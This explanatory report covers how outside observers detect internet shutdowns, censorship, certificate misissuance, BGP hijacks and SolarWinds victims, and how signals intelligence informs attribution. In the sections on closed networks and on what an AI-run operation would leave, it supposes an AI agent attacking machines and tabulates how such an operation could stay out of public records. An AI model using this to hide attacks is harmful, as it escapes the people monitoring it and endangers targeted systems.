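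The records also show differences between networks. One provider kept all 83 of its prefixes until 20:46 on 31 January, then lost them almost simultaneously, and its telescope traffic stopped at the same moment. Its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange and the National Bank of Egypt, which may be why the government spared it at first. Dainotti and colleagues also plotted the order in which the other large providers disappeared, but they warn against inferring the order of decisions from the plot, because routers sometimes delay their messages and their clocks aren't always synchronized.

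Egypt's routes came back from 09:29 on 2 February, and the telescope traffic was back to normal by 10:00.

In Libya, a few weeks later, the two kinds of record disagreed. Telescope traffic revealed that someone was filtering packets as well as withdrawing routes, a combination that, according to CAIDA, nobody else had publicised. Dainotti and colleagues believe the government was testing a firewall before it turned to the cruder method of withdrawing routes. Route withdrawals are public because other networks have to learn of them, but packet filtering involves no such notice, so an observer has to send test packets or measure traffic to detect it.

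### How an observatory raises an alarm

The shutdowns of 2011 led to a permanent monitoring service, Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA). It began at CAIDA and moved to Georgia Tech with Alberto Dainotti in 2021. IODA publishes three main signals for each country and for many regions and providers:

- **Routing.** IODA combines the RouteViews and RIS data into a new picture of the routing table every five minutes. APNIC's *IODA* (2024) explains that it counts the /24 blocks that at least half of the collectors' neighbours can see.
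- **Active probing.** It sends test packets to 4.2 million /24 blocks at least once every ten minutes and records which ones answer.
- **Background traffic.** It counts the unsolicited packets that reach a telescope from each country.

An alarm needs a threshold. In its simplest form, the observatory compares the current value x with a baseline b from recent history and raises an alarm when

x / b < θ

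The right value of θ depends on the signal. IODA describes routing as so stable that even a small drop can indicate a disruption, so θ can be close to 1. Telescope traffic rises and falls with the time of day, and a DDoS attack on a single Egyptian website can multiply it, so the same threshold would produce constant false alarms. One improvement is to forecast each country's traffic from its own daily pattern and compare the next measurement with the forecast. In a test on CAIDA's data, this method caught 90% of documented outages with a false-positive rate of 2%.

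If a signal gave a false alarm in 2% of the 288 five-minute intervals in a day, it would do so about six times a day for every country. If a second signal were equally unreliable and its errors were unrelated to the first's, both would be wrong together in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of intervals, or about once every nine days. Requiring both signals would also miss more real outages, because two signals that each catch 90% of them would both catch only 81%. Some errors are related, however. A power cut or a broken cable stops probe replies and telescope traffic together, so agreement between them is good evidence that a country has lost its connection but not that anyone ordered a shutdown.

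Disagreement can be just as informative. If the routes are intact but nothing answers a probe, the likeliest explanation is a filter.

Cloudflare Radar counts requests from each country to the websites Cloudflare serves and to its public name resolver. These counts reflect what people manage to do online, so they show filtering that leaves routes unchanged, but they also vary with holidays, evacuations and power cuts. NetBlocks, a monitoring organisation in London, combines probes, traffic and routing data from its own and other sources, and posts the results on social media, often while an event is still under way. Its conclusions are harder for outsiders to check than Radar's. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026) found in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* that NetBlocks had published no evidence for one important claim about how Iran was filtering the web, although another project's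 open data supported it.

### Iran, June 2025

In November 2019, Iran's government ordered providers to cut their international connections, in a shutdown much like Egypt's. It took more than 24 hours to complete, because each provider carried out the order separately, and it was obvious from abroad. By June 2025, the government had a central filter at the national border, which it used instead during the twelve-day war with Israel.

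The first drop came on 13 June, and the government confirmed the cause that day by announcing "temporary restrictions". Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), written with the IODA team and the technology organisation ASL19, points out that without this statement, bomb damage or people fleeing the cities could have explained the drop. The near-total shutdown began on 18 June. Web traffic in Cloudflare's records fell almost to zero at about 12:00 UTC, and international traffic dropped by about 90% overall. Traffic stayed at that level until the early hours of 21 June and returned to expected levels on 25 June.

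Iran's internet routes remained in place throughout the blackout. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) cites research showing that Iran's filter forwards only name lookups and web traffic and silently drops everything else. Inside the country, banks and government services kept running over the National Information Network, a state-controlled domestic internet.

Miaan Group call this a "stealth blackout" and state that monitors relying on routing or on ping, a basic test of whether a machine answers, did not detect it immediately. They are right about routing, since the shutdown was invisible in the routing table. The claim about ping fits poorly with their own timeline, in which IODA's connectivity measurements fell from about 12:50 UTC, less than an hour after Cloudflare's. Anyone who also checked traffic or probes could see the shutdown the same afternoon.

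The more serious gap was in data on which sites and services still worked. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) collects this data from volunteers, who run its app to test their own connections. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes a tool for getting round censorship, OONI received 121,333 measurements from Iran in June 2025, about 4,000 a day on average, but fewer than 200 on 19–20 June. The number fell because the volunteers' phones could no longer send in results.

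One research team was already studying Iran's censorship when the shutdown began. Its paper, *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*, reports that the authorities began blocking QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic, before the shutdown and kept blocking it afterwards. Others tested individual services from abroad. According to Cui's *When Networks Stay Up, But Services Disappear*, these tests showed that the shutdown spread in phases across networks and services and then lifted unevenly.

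### Iran, January 2026

Protests over prices and the falling currency began in late December 2025. From the 29th, people in Tehran and several provincial cities reported local outages, heavy slowdowns and failing VPNs, the encrypted tunnels that many Iranians use to avoid censorship. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) reports that these outages were too small to appear in the national traffic statistics of Kentik, a network monitoring company.

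Some traces did appear elsewhere. *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) reports that HTTP/3, which runs over QUIC, fell from up to 40% of web requests from the mobile provider IranCell to 5% on the evening of 31 December. Aceto and colleagues found that traffic Cloudflare classed as human had dropped to about 35% of its maximum by 4 January, while the share from automated programs grew. They suggest that people give up on a bad connection while programs keep trying. But 2 January was a public holiday, and traffic recovered on the 5th, so nobody could have been confident what these figures meant without the reports from inside the country.

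The shutdown itself came on 8 January:

1. At 11:42 UTC the state telecom company TIC, which carries most of Iran's international traffic, began withdrawing its IPv6 routes. The IPv6 address space that Iranian networks announced soon fell by 98.5%.
2. At 16:30 traffic over IPv4 began to collapse. It was down nearly 90% within half an hour and had practically stopped by 18:45.
3. At 19:00 TIC disconnected from several foreign carriers, including Russia's Rostelecom.

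Few Iranians would have noticed the IPv6 withdrawal that came first. Madory puts IPv6 at less than 1% of the traffic into Iran. Cloudflare's figure was about 12% before the withdrawal, but it counts human-generated traffic to Cloudflare's own servers rather than the volume of all data crossing the border. The withdrawal gave almost five hours' warning of the wider shutdown. In Egypt, by contrast, the country's one visible IPv6 block stayed up while IPv4 went down.

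Almost no machines in Iran answered IODA's probes after that, yet 98% of the country's IPv4 space was still in the routing table. Madory explains that keeping the routes lets the government connect chosen users and block everyone else, which it couldn't do if the whole country were unreachable. Traffic records from the following days support this. Several universities came back online for a few hours on 9 January, and from the 13th a small daily rhythm appeared in traffic to TIC's own network, probably from people with permission to connect.

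Public sources give different lengths for the shutdown. Aceto and colleagues count ten days, up to the first signs of recovery on 18 January, though traffic soon fell back to almost nothing. VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026) gives 20 days. IODA's probes began to receive large numbers of replies on the evening of 26 January, but traffic was still only about a quarter of its earlier level. OONI's tests showed a complete block on WhatsApp, which had mostly worked before.

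### From February to December 2026

Iran cut itself off again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel began military operations. NetBlocks put connectivity at about 4% of normal and at 1% a day later, while Cloudflare recorded traffic below 0.1% of its recent maximum. These figures are compatible, because a network can respond to a few probes while almost nobody on it can load a website.

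This shutdown lasted 88 days, which NetBlocks called the longest nationwide blackout on record, according to VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* (2026). IPinfo (2026), a company that sells data about IP addresses, found that state bodies, universities and some cloud providers kept the most connectivity. These matched the groups the government had designed an access scheme for.

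| Shutdown | IPv4 routes | Answers to outside tests | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | 94% of prefixes gone within hours | 1% of path tests reached a responding machine, against 16–17% normally | Telescope packets fell sharply |
| Iran, November 2019 | Many withdrawn, provider by provider | Abrupt drop | About 5% of normal |
| Iran, June 2025 | Still announced | Fell on 18 June | About 10% of normal |
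| Iran, January 2026 | About 98% still routed | About 3% | Almost zero |
| Iran, February–May 2026 | Stable | NetBlocks' measure near 1% | Below 0.1% of recent maximum |

President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered the connection restored on 26 May. Traffic that day peaked at only 40% of the year's maximum, according to Cloudflare (2026), and IPv6 was still missing. Two days later, in Kentik's data, international traffic was at about 60% of its level before 8 January. Filterwatch (2026), a project of the Miaan Group that monitors Iran's internet, accuses the authorities of opening the gateways just enough for automated monitors to register a recovery, while still restricting bandwidth. The gap between reachability and traffic is well documented, but Filterwatch inferred the motive, and a government that simply wanted to keep the filter in place would have produced much the same data.

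Observers therefore now compare traffic volumes with a baseline from before January, test particular services, and read both alongside user reports, rather than treating any one signal as "the internet in Iran". In June, ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) used such reports to conclude that it had not. A court had halted Pezeshkian's order by then or soon afterwards, and a government spokesperson later admitted that some agencies deliberately slow connections. In October the American organisation Freedom House gave Iran nine points out of 100 for internet freedom and described a "two-tier" system in which only a limited group has unrestricted access. On 1 December, *Iran's Internet* (Novak, 2026) still reported restricted connections and a profitable black market in VPNs. Novak writes for an opposition outlet, but the other reports also describe restricted access.

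### Why closed networks are hard to measure

A country can be difficult to observe from abroad even while it is connected to the internet. Iran's National Information Network uses addresses beginning with 10, which are reserved for private use, so machines abroad can't send packets to them. Madory and the researcher Collin Anderson were able to map the network in 2012 only because they had access to servers inside Iran. Iranian providers also put many customers behind each public address. Aceto and colleagues note that this makes it hard for IODA and Cloudflare to detect a slowdown that affects only one town.

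Independent vantage points in Iran are scarce. Sanctions make it hard to rent servers there, and volunteers who run tests may be putting themselves in danger. Active probing also has technical limits. *Durbin* (Enayet and Heidemann, 2024) explains that active probing is precise to about ten minutes and 256 addresses but can't see behind firewalls or into IPv6. Passive methods can see behind firewalls but are usually less precise.

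China's Great Firewall, the filtering system on its international connections, leaves most of the country's networks visible in BGP. It breaks forbidden connections, often by sending forged packets that make both ends close the connection. Early studies reviewed by Dainotti and colleagues found that some of this filtering happened well inside China rather than at the border, and that two large providers had placed their equipment differently. More recent work found a separate provincial firewall in Henan, which researchers could study because they had servers there. Most Chinese users rely on Chinese services hosted in China. A WeChat message between two people in China needn't cross the border, so foreign carriers have no record of it.

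Russia filters closer to its users. A 2019 law requires internet providers to install filtering boxes, known by the Russian initials TSPU, that the communications regulator Roskomnadzor controls centrally. In March 2021 Roskomnadzor used them to slow Twitter down without blocking it. Monitoring routes or pings would not have revealed the slowdown, because the routes didn't change and machines still answered pings. Researchers confirmed it by comparing download speeds from inside Russia. They also found that the filter matched any site name containing "t.co", Twitter's short address, so it slowed microsoft.com as well.

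### What outsiders can still learn

Censored Planet, a project at the University of Michigan, measures censorship without volunteers in the country being studied. In one of its methods, a computer abroad asks an ordinary web server in that country for a forbidden site. The server doesn't host the site and should return an error. If the connection breaks instead, and a request for a harmless name gets the normal error, something on the path has probably reacted to the forbidden name. This works only where the filter inspects incoming as well as outgoing traffic, as the filters in Iran, China and Turkmenistan do, according to Aceto and colleagues.

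OONI can detect that kind of filter because its tests run from a user's own connection, and it publishes the results as open data. Its coverage is limited because its volunteers aren't a random sample of the population and can't report during a shutdown. The two projects are therefore most useful together, as are probes and routing data.

Both can show how a connection failed, but they rarely reveal who caused the failure or why. On 20 August 2025, forged packets broke encrypted web connections between China and the rest of the world for about 74 minutes. Researchers recorded the packets and found that they didn't match any known Great Firewall equipment, but couldn't determine whether the cause was a new device, a test or a mistake.

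In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with links to the Great Firewall's chief designer, and from a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents showed that Geedge had sold filtering systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, a customer list that probing from abroad could not have produced. They also described functions that cannot be detected from outside traffic, such as linking an online activity to a named subscriber or identifying everyone who has used a particular VPN. The leak is better evidence of what the company built and sold than of what is running in China today.

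Most of the organisations doing this work depend on the United States. Aceto and colleagues found that the observatories covering Iran are mainly based or funded there, and that the European Union has no comparable project. IODA's funders include the US National Science Foundation and the Open Technology Fund, whose own grant the US government tried to cancel in 2025. A US policy change could leave several supposedly independent observers short of money at once.

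### A missing country and a hidden event

A national shutdown is easy to detect because it removes traffic that many people already record. Cloudflare loses visitors, IODA's probes go unanswered and infected computers stop reaching the telescope. To hide the shutdown, a government would have to fake all of this traffic at the right volume and rhythm. An event inside a closed network that is working normally does not reduce this traffic and may not add to it, so it may leave no trace in these records.

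A worm that spread only among the private addresses of Iran's national network would never contact a network telescope. An AI agent could spread in the same way, and if it used a model hosted in the country, its requests to that model wouldn't cross the border either. Foreign observers would probably notice the agent only if it attacked something abroad, and even then they might trace it only as far as a domestic cloud company, as happened with suspected agent activity traced to Tencent Cloud. The country's own providers and security services could have detailed records, but outsiders would have to wait for a leak or a witness. Outsiders had a similar problem in January 2026, when Iran's authorities disrupted the domestic network as well. Probes from abroad can't reach that network's private addresses, so outsiders depended largely on people inside Iran to learn about the disruption.

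## Certificates, routes and domain records: what public logs reveal

On the open internet, most operations need a domain name, a certificate and a route before anyone can reach them, and other people keep records of all three. Certificate logs and BGP archives are public, while passive DNS data mostly belongs to companies that sell it or share it with researchers. Evidence of an attack or a mistake has sometimes gone unnoticed in these records for months because nobody searched them. An operation confined to a closed national network may leave no trace abroad.

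### DigiNotar, 2011

Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any domain name. A break-in at one small authority can therefore endanger every website.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs such a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. An intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. Staff found out on 19 July, after repairing an automatic test that compared the certificates issued with the company's own records. They revoked the false certificates they could find but missed one that covered google.com's subdomains. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticises DigiNotar in *Operation Black Tulip* for not reporting the attack immediately to customers or the authorities.

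Attackers used the missed certificate for weeks to pose as Google and intercept traffic from people in Iran. On 28 August, a customer of an Iranian internet provider wrote on a Google help forum that Chrome had blocked the site. Chrome had a built-in list of acceptable certificates for Google's sites, a technique called pinning. A browser without that list would have accepted the certificate. Germany's government CERT alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar, and the company revoked the certificate on 29 August.

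DigiNotar's own server held the best record of the interception. Many browsers check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid, and the server had logged those requests. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that requests about the false Google certificate came from 298,140 IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. They call this a very rough guide to the number of victims, because people share addresses and some older browsers don't make the check. The server logged these requests throughout the attack, but the company revoked the certificate only after the forum post.

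The investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs on the issuing servers. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September.

### How a certificate log works

Google's Ben Laurie, in *Certificate Transparency*, explains why the company didn't simply extend pinning to every website. A site that lost its cryptographic key would be unreachable until its pin expired. Another proposal was to scan the internet for certificates and warn people about unfamiliar ones, but a site that had just renewed its certificate would look suspicious too. Google decided to make certificates public, so that the owner of a name could spot one they had never requested. The system works as follows:

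1. The certificate authority prepares a draft certificate, which browsers won't accept, and submits it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate within a fixed period. According to Certificate Transparency, the project's website, this is usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and sends it to the website's owner.
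4. The browser checks for the timestamps when somebody visits the site. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
5. Monitors, which anyone can run, read the new entries and alert the owners of the names in them.

The system would be worthless if a log's operator could quietly delete an entry. Each log therefore arranges its certificates in a Merkle tree, built with a hash function H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same fingerprint. For four certificates, c1 to c4, the tree is:

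h1 = H(c1), h2 = H(c2), h3 = H(c3), h4 = H(c4)

left = H(h1, h2), right = H(h3, h4)

root = H(left, right)

The operator signs the root, which would change if anyone altered a single certificate. To prove that c3 is in the log, the operator only has to supply h4 and "left". The person checking computes h3 from the certificate, then "right", then the root, and compares the result with the signed root. The number of fingerprints in the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of certificates, so about 30 are enough for a log of a billion. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's. The operator could still show different trees to different people, so browsers and monitors also need to compare the roots they receive.

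If browsers had enforced this system in 2011, they would have refused the DigiNotar intruder's Google certificate unless it was logged, and logging it would have made it public within about a day. The intruder could have avoided this only by taking over enough logs as well as the authority. But as Laurie writes, "Logs are useful only if someone is watching them," and somebody at Google would still have had to notice the entry.

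### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare's public name resolver is at 1.1.1.1. Its certificate lists that address as well as a domain name, because a device has to reach its resolver before it can look up any names. A false certificate for 1.1.1.1 could help an attacker read or change a user's encrypted lookups.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina submitted them to the public logs. It revoked some within minutes, but one from 24 May 2025 remained valid for more than 100 days. The first certificate was over 18 months old when a post on the technology forum Hacker News drew attention to the problem on 1 September 2025.

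Cloudflare should have been among the first to notice the certificates, since it runs certificate logs and offers its customers a monitoring service. It gives three reasons for missing them. Its monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, its alerts weren't filtered well enough, and it owns too many names for staff to review the alerts by hand. Because there were so many irrelevant alerts, it hadn't switched them on for all of its domains.

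Cloudflare at first misjudged two direct warnings, sent through its vulnerability programme on 2 and 3 September. A researcher, whom CyberInsider names as Youfu Zhang, then reported the certificates on a public mailing list. Cloudflare's team picked up a mailing-list report at 10:59 UTC on 3 September and declared an incident just over an hour later. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. The response took less than 20 hours, following a year and a half without action.

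Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal testing and that somebody had entered the wrong address. The other names on them, such as test1.hr and ssltest5, fit that explanation. Fina also said it had destroyed the private keys, which Cloudflare cannot verify. An attacker would have needed one of those keys, a victim whose device trusted Fina and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, but the lists used by Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not.

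Unmitigated Risk (2025), a security blog, warned that an attacker could have combined such a certificate with a false BGP route. Cloudflare checked old BGP announcements and found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1. That check could not rule out an attacker already on the connection between a user and Cloudflare.

Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because most programs that make encrypted name lookups don't require a certificate to be in a log. A malicious authority could have kept these certificates out of the logs. Until recently, even Chrome's rules allowed authorities to issue unlogged certificates, although the browser rejected them, as Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* explains. Chrome then told authorities to log all their public certificates by 15 June 2026, according to DigiCert (2026), a large certificate authority. But Google Chrome's *Chrome Root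 Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) applies only to authorities that Chrome trusts, and Fina wasn't one of them. Microsoft (2025) described log checking on Windows as opt-in, and in March 2026 Microsoft (2026) listed an approved set of logs among its plans. An authority trusted only by Microsoft might therefore still issue a certificate that never appears in a log.

### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube, 2008

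On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and accidentally cut it off for much of the world. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses. Pakistan Telecom announced a smaller block of 256 that contained all three addresses of youtube.com. Routers prefer the smallest block that includes the address they are looking for, so the false route won wherever it arrived. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reconstructs the event from the RIS collectors' records:

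- **18:47 UTC:** Pakistan Telecom announced the block, and its provider PCCW Global passed the announcement on. Within two minutes it had spread as far as it ever would in the RIS data.
- **20:07:** YouTube announced the same 256 addresses. Routers now had to choose between two equally specific routes, often by taking the shorter path, so Pakistan Telecom kept some of the traffic.
- **20:18:** YouTube announced the addresses again as two blocks of 128. Routers that received these sent traffic to YouTube, but many never did, since networks often ignore such small blocks.
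- **21:01:** PCCW Global withdrew the false route.

The hijack was visible in the BGP paths, where the last network number is the origin, the network that claims to hold the addresses. RIPE NCC's own network had no separate route to the 256 addresses before 18:47. It then had a path ending in 17557, Pakistan Telecom's number, and from 20:52 one ending in 36561, YouTube's. Antony, Karrenberg and colleagues (2008) had about 300 such vantage points to compare in *YouTube Hijacking (February 24th 2008) Analysis of BGP Routing Dynamics*. RouteViews archives announcements in the same form, so anyone can search its collection and RIPE NCC's for a new origin or an unexpected smaller block. CircleID notes that several services already sent alerts about such changes in 2008. The collectors couldn't measure how many people had lost access to YouTube.

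A change of origin is usually legitimate. Companies switch providers, sell address blocks, merge, or hire a DDoS protection firm that announces their addresses for them. Even YouTube's repair would have set off a simple alarm, because it also involved announcing new, smaller blocks. An observer has to know who is entitled to announce the addresses, which the BGP record doesn't show.

Public routing logs don't record why a network announced addresses it didn't control. In *YouTube IP Hijacking* (2008), a mailing-list discussion, one network operator suspected badly designed filters at Pakistan Telecom and its provider rather than malice. The head of Pakistan's telecoms regulator suggested that YouTube's wider problems came from a malfunction elsewhere, according to the slides *YouTube Hijacked* (2008). The slides also list earlier cases of such announcements, including one in 2006 by the American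 utility Con Edison.

### What route-origin validation has changed

At the time of the YouTube incident, members of the RIPE community were discussing digital certificates for address blocks. These now exist, and the holder of a block can publish a signed record stating which network may announce it and how small the announced pieces may be. Routers that perform route-origin validation reject announcements that contradict such a record. If YouTube had signed one and PCCW Global had checked it, the false route would probably not have spread beyond Pakistan.

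Cloudflare wrote in 2025 that growing adoption of signed routing records makes it harder for hijacks to spread widely. The records also give observers a better test for hijacks than a change of origin alone. A legitimate change passes if the address holder has updated the record, although holders sometimes forget.

The protection is still incomplete in 2026. It doesn't cover address blocks that have no signed record. It also checks only the last network in the path, so an attacker can pass the check by putting the rightful holder's network number there and posing as its neighbour.

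Partial adoption can make a hijack harder to observe. A network may reject the false route to YouTube's 256 addresses but keep the genuine route to the larger block, which leads through a neighbour that doesn't validate. It then hands traffic for those addresses to the neighbour, which has accepted the false route and sends the packets to Pakistan. The first network's routing table looks normal, and so does the copy it sends to a collector. Only a collector fed by the neighbour, or by another network that had accepted the false route, would show the hijack.

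### The names inside the SolarWinds lookups

In 2020 attackers hid malware called SUNBURST in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the American company SolarWinds. The security firm FireEye disclosed the attack in December, after intelligence agencies had missed it. Infected machines contacted the attackers by looking up long, random-looking domain names ending in avsvmcloud.com.

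Netresec's *Reassembling Victim Domain Fragments from SUNBURST DNS* (2020) explains that many of the names SUNBURST looked up contained part of the victim's internal domain name in a simple code, together with an identifier for the machine. The attackers could therefore use the lookups to pick out the victims that interested them.

One lookup contained the characters "eoip02jovt6i2v0c", which decode to "city.kingston." This could have been a Kingston in Jamaica, Canada, Australia or the United States. Longer names were split across several lookups, each containing the machine's identifier, scrambled with a key that was also in the lookup. Netresec, a company that makes software for examining network traffic, wrote a free tool to unscramble the identifiers and join the pieces. The full name was city.kingston.on.ca, which belongs to the city of Kingston, Ontario.

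Passive DNS databases had been storing these lookups for months. They usually leave out who made a lookup, but in this case the domain name identified the victim. QiAnXin's RedDrip team published a decoder on 16 December. The next day the security firm Prevasio published a list of victims in *Sunburst Backdoor, Part II* (2020). According to Security Affairs, such lists included Cisco, Deloitte, Intel and Nvidia.

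An entry on these lists meant that an organisation had installed the infected update, not that anyone had stolen its data. Netresec's *Finding Targeted SUNBURST Victims with pDNS* described a way to narrow the lists, using a single bit that changed in a machine's later lookups once the attackers had selected it for the next stage. In January 2021, Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* applied this test to more than 35,000 published names and found 23 internal domains that had reached that stage. It estimated that about 99.5% of infected installations never reached it.

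Internal names can also be misleading. "nsanet.local" had nothing to do with the National Security Agency. The attackers selected "WincoreWindows.local", which belonged to a manufacturer of windows and doors in West Virginia, and Netresec thinks they mistook the company for Microsoft.

The data came from sellers and volunteers. Farsight's DNSDB database is a commercial product, and the data company Zetalytics gave Prevasio a larger set of lookups. The researcher John Bambenek and the DNS engineer Paul Vixie were among those who helped collect and share records, but Netresec found the most complete set in a spreadsheet from the Twitter user VriesHd. National CERTs typically also have access to passive DNS, and several helped Netresec notify victims. Many of the victims already knew about the attack, even if they hadn't announced it.

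Nobody could recreate this history afterwards. DomainTools notes that Microsoft took over avsvmcloud.com and pointed it to a single address, so new lookups couldn't show how the attackers had answered earlier ones. The records were also of little use for the last stage of the attack, when the attackers used separate servers for each victim and sometimes for each machine. DomainTools concluded that a shared list of domains and addresses was practically useless at that stage.

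### Who queries the records

YouTube responded to the diversion in 80 minutes because its site had disappeared, and the BGP archives mainly helped explain the outage. Fina's certificates caused no outage, so nothing prompted anyone to search for them. One of the SolarWinds lookups shows that the attackers had selected a machine belonging to Pima County, Arizona, by 11 June 2020, six months before FireEye's disclosure. But outsiders had no reason to query avsvmcloud.com, and the attackers had made the full domain names resemble those of Amazon's cloud services.

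Public records are most useful for early warning when someone already knows what should be in them. Cloudflare knows which certificates it has ordered, so it can write a rule that flags all the others. No one has a comparable list for a stranger's new domain, so an investigator usually needs a first clue from elsewhere before the records can reveal related servers and victims.

Certificate logs also close, and their records may then survive only in independent copies made beforehand. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026. In June 2026, when DigiCert was about to close some of its logs, an outside developer complained that nobody could copy them in time. Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*, agreed to delay closing one group of logs but not the others.

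### What an AI-run operation would leave

An AI agent that attacked other machines, or that somebody used to do so, would leave the same infrastructure records as a human attacker.

| Action | Where it would appear | How it could stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Registering and using a new domain | Passive DNS, once someone looks it up through a resolver with a sensor | Use an existing website or service |
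| Getting a public certificate | Certificate logs, usually within a day | Use a private certificate |
| Renting a server | Passive DNS, if a domain points to it; active scans, if it answers them | Give it no domain and block unknown visitors |
| Announcing its own address block | Routing collectors, within minutes | Rent addresses that a cloud company already announces |
| Sending requests to a commercial model | Nothing distinctive, because many customers use the same domain | No effort needed |

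An attacker who controls the software at both ends of a connection can easily use a private certificate, because that software can accept any certificate the attacker chooses.

None of these records would show that an AI system had taken the action. Programs routinely request certificates, and Chrome's policy says that routine issuance and renewal should not involve human input. Authorities that Chrome trusts must support automation for all their website certificates by March 2027. Hundreds of similar domains registered within an hour might reveal a campaign, but a simple script could have registered them.

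An agent may not need new infrastructure. If it moved between existing machines with stolen passwords and sent its requests to a model provider's usual address, it would add nothing to certificate logs or BGP archives.

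## The Sony hack of 2014: what signals intelligence sees and withholds

Public logs rarely show who was behind an attack. Governments can sometimes find out through signals intelligence, the interception and analysis of communications, but they seldom publish what they find. In late November 2014, attackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped computers at Sony Pictures and released employees' emails and salaries. The US government blamed North Korea within a month, and a number of security experts didn't believe it.

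### The accusation and the doubters

North Korea had a motive, since Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy in which the CIA recruits journalists to assassinate Kim Jong Un. By 17 December unnamed officials were telling reporters that the North was involved, according to Fortune's *U.S. sees North Korea as culprit in Sony hack* (2014). The FBI made the accusation officially two days later and gave three technical reasons:

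- The malware resembled earlier North Korean programs. MPR News' *FBI formally accuses North Korea in Sony hacking* (2014) mentions similar lines of code, encryption and methods of deleting data.
- The malware contained several fixed IP addresses, and machines linked to North Korea had communicated with them, according to the FBI statement reprinted by Dissent (2014), in *FBI Update on Sony Investigation*.
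- The tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and media in March 2013, an attack also blamed on the North, as The Washington Times (2014) reported.

None of this was conclusive. Attackers copy one another's code, and several groups may relay traffic through the same compromised machine. The comparison with the 2013 attack helps only if North Korea carried out that attack. Marc Rogers, then a security researcher at Cloudflare, publicly raised objections like these.

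The security firm Norse went further and suspected a small group that included former Sony employees. The blog Rogers Park Bench (2014) collected the firm's statements. On 27 December, Norse's head said North Korea was "unequivocally" not responsible, and three days later a colleague said the North had only praised the attack after its discovery. Norse briefed the FBI, which didn't change its conclusion. Norse hadn't published enough evidence for others to check its theory either.

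The FBI said from the start that it couldn't disclose all of its sources and methods (Krebs on Security, 2014). In January 2015 its director, James Comey, added that the attackers had sometimes forgotten to use relays and had connected from addresses that only North Koreans used, but he didn't publish the addresses.

### What the NSA reportedly had

*N.S.A. Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say* (Sanger and Fackler, 2015), published in The New York Times on 18 January 2015, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) began breaking into North Korean networks in 2010. The agency got in through the Chinese networks that connect the country to the outside world and through links in Malaysia, with help from South Korea and other allies. It then tried to place malware that could track many of the computers the North's hackers used, according to a passage quoted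 in Hot Air's *Officials* (2015). CNN's *NSA hacking since 2010 led U.S. to blame North Korea* (2015) reported that this information ultimately led President Barack Obama to accuse the North directly.

The report relied on former officials, experts the government had briefed, and a newly disclosed NSA document. The document supports the claim that the NSA had access, but not the claim about what the agency learned of the Sony attack. Some of the officials may have wanted to silence the doubters.

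If the account is right, it explains why the FBI published such limited evidence. A log copied from a North Korean hacker's computer would have been far more convincing, but the North would have learned from it which computer the NSA had compromised. It could have removed the NSA's malware, searched other machines for it and changed its methods before the next attack. Publishing the similarities in the malware used against Sony risked much less, because security firms could already examine the same code. Even the newspaper report gave the North a reason to check its connections through China and Malaysia.

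The access didn't prevent the attack on Sony. According to the Times, the attackers' September phishing emails hadn't looked unusual, and investigators understood their importance only afterwards.

Better evidence became public in September 2018, when the US Justice Department unsealed charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over the Sony attack, WannaCry and a theft from Bangladesh's central bank. Investigators had used about 100 search warrants to examine roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and they linked accounts used in the Sony attack to North Korean IP addresses. The doubters were therefore probably wrong about who attacked Sony. But they had to wait almost four years for detailed evidence, and most of it came from companies' records, which prosecutors could cite without exposing an NSA operation.

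### How much states collect

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. The Guardian used them to describe Tempora, a British programme for tapping fibre-optic cables, and XKeyscore, an NSA system for searching intercepted traffic. The US government then declassified some court rulings and published a few figures.

| Collection | Scale | Where the figure comes from |
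|---|---|---|
| Tempora | Over 200 cables tapped, at least 46 processed at once; content kept for three days, metadata for 30 | The Guardian, June 2013 |
| XKeyscore | At least 41 billion records stored in one 30-day period of 2012 | The Guardian, July 2013 |
| Communications acquired under Section 702, a US surveillance law | Over 250 million internet communications a year, about 9% of them from cables and the rest from providers | A 2011 court ruling, declassified in 2013 |
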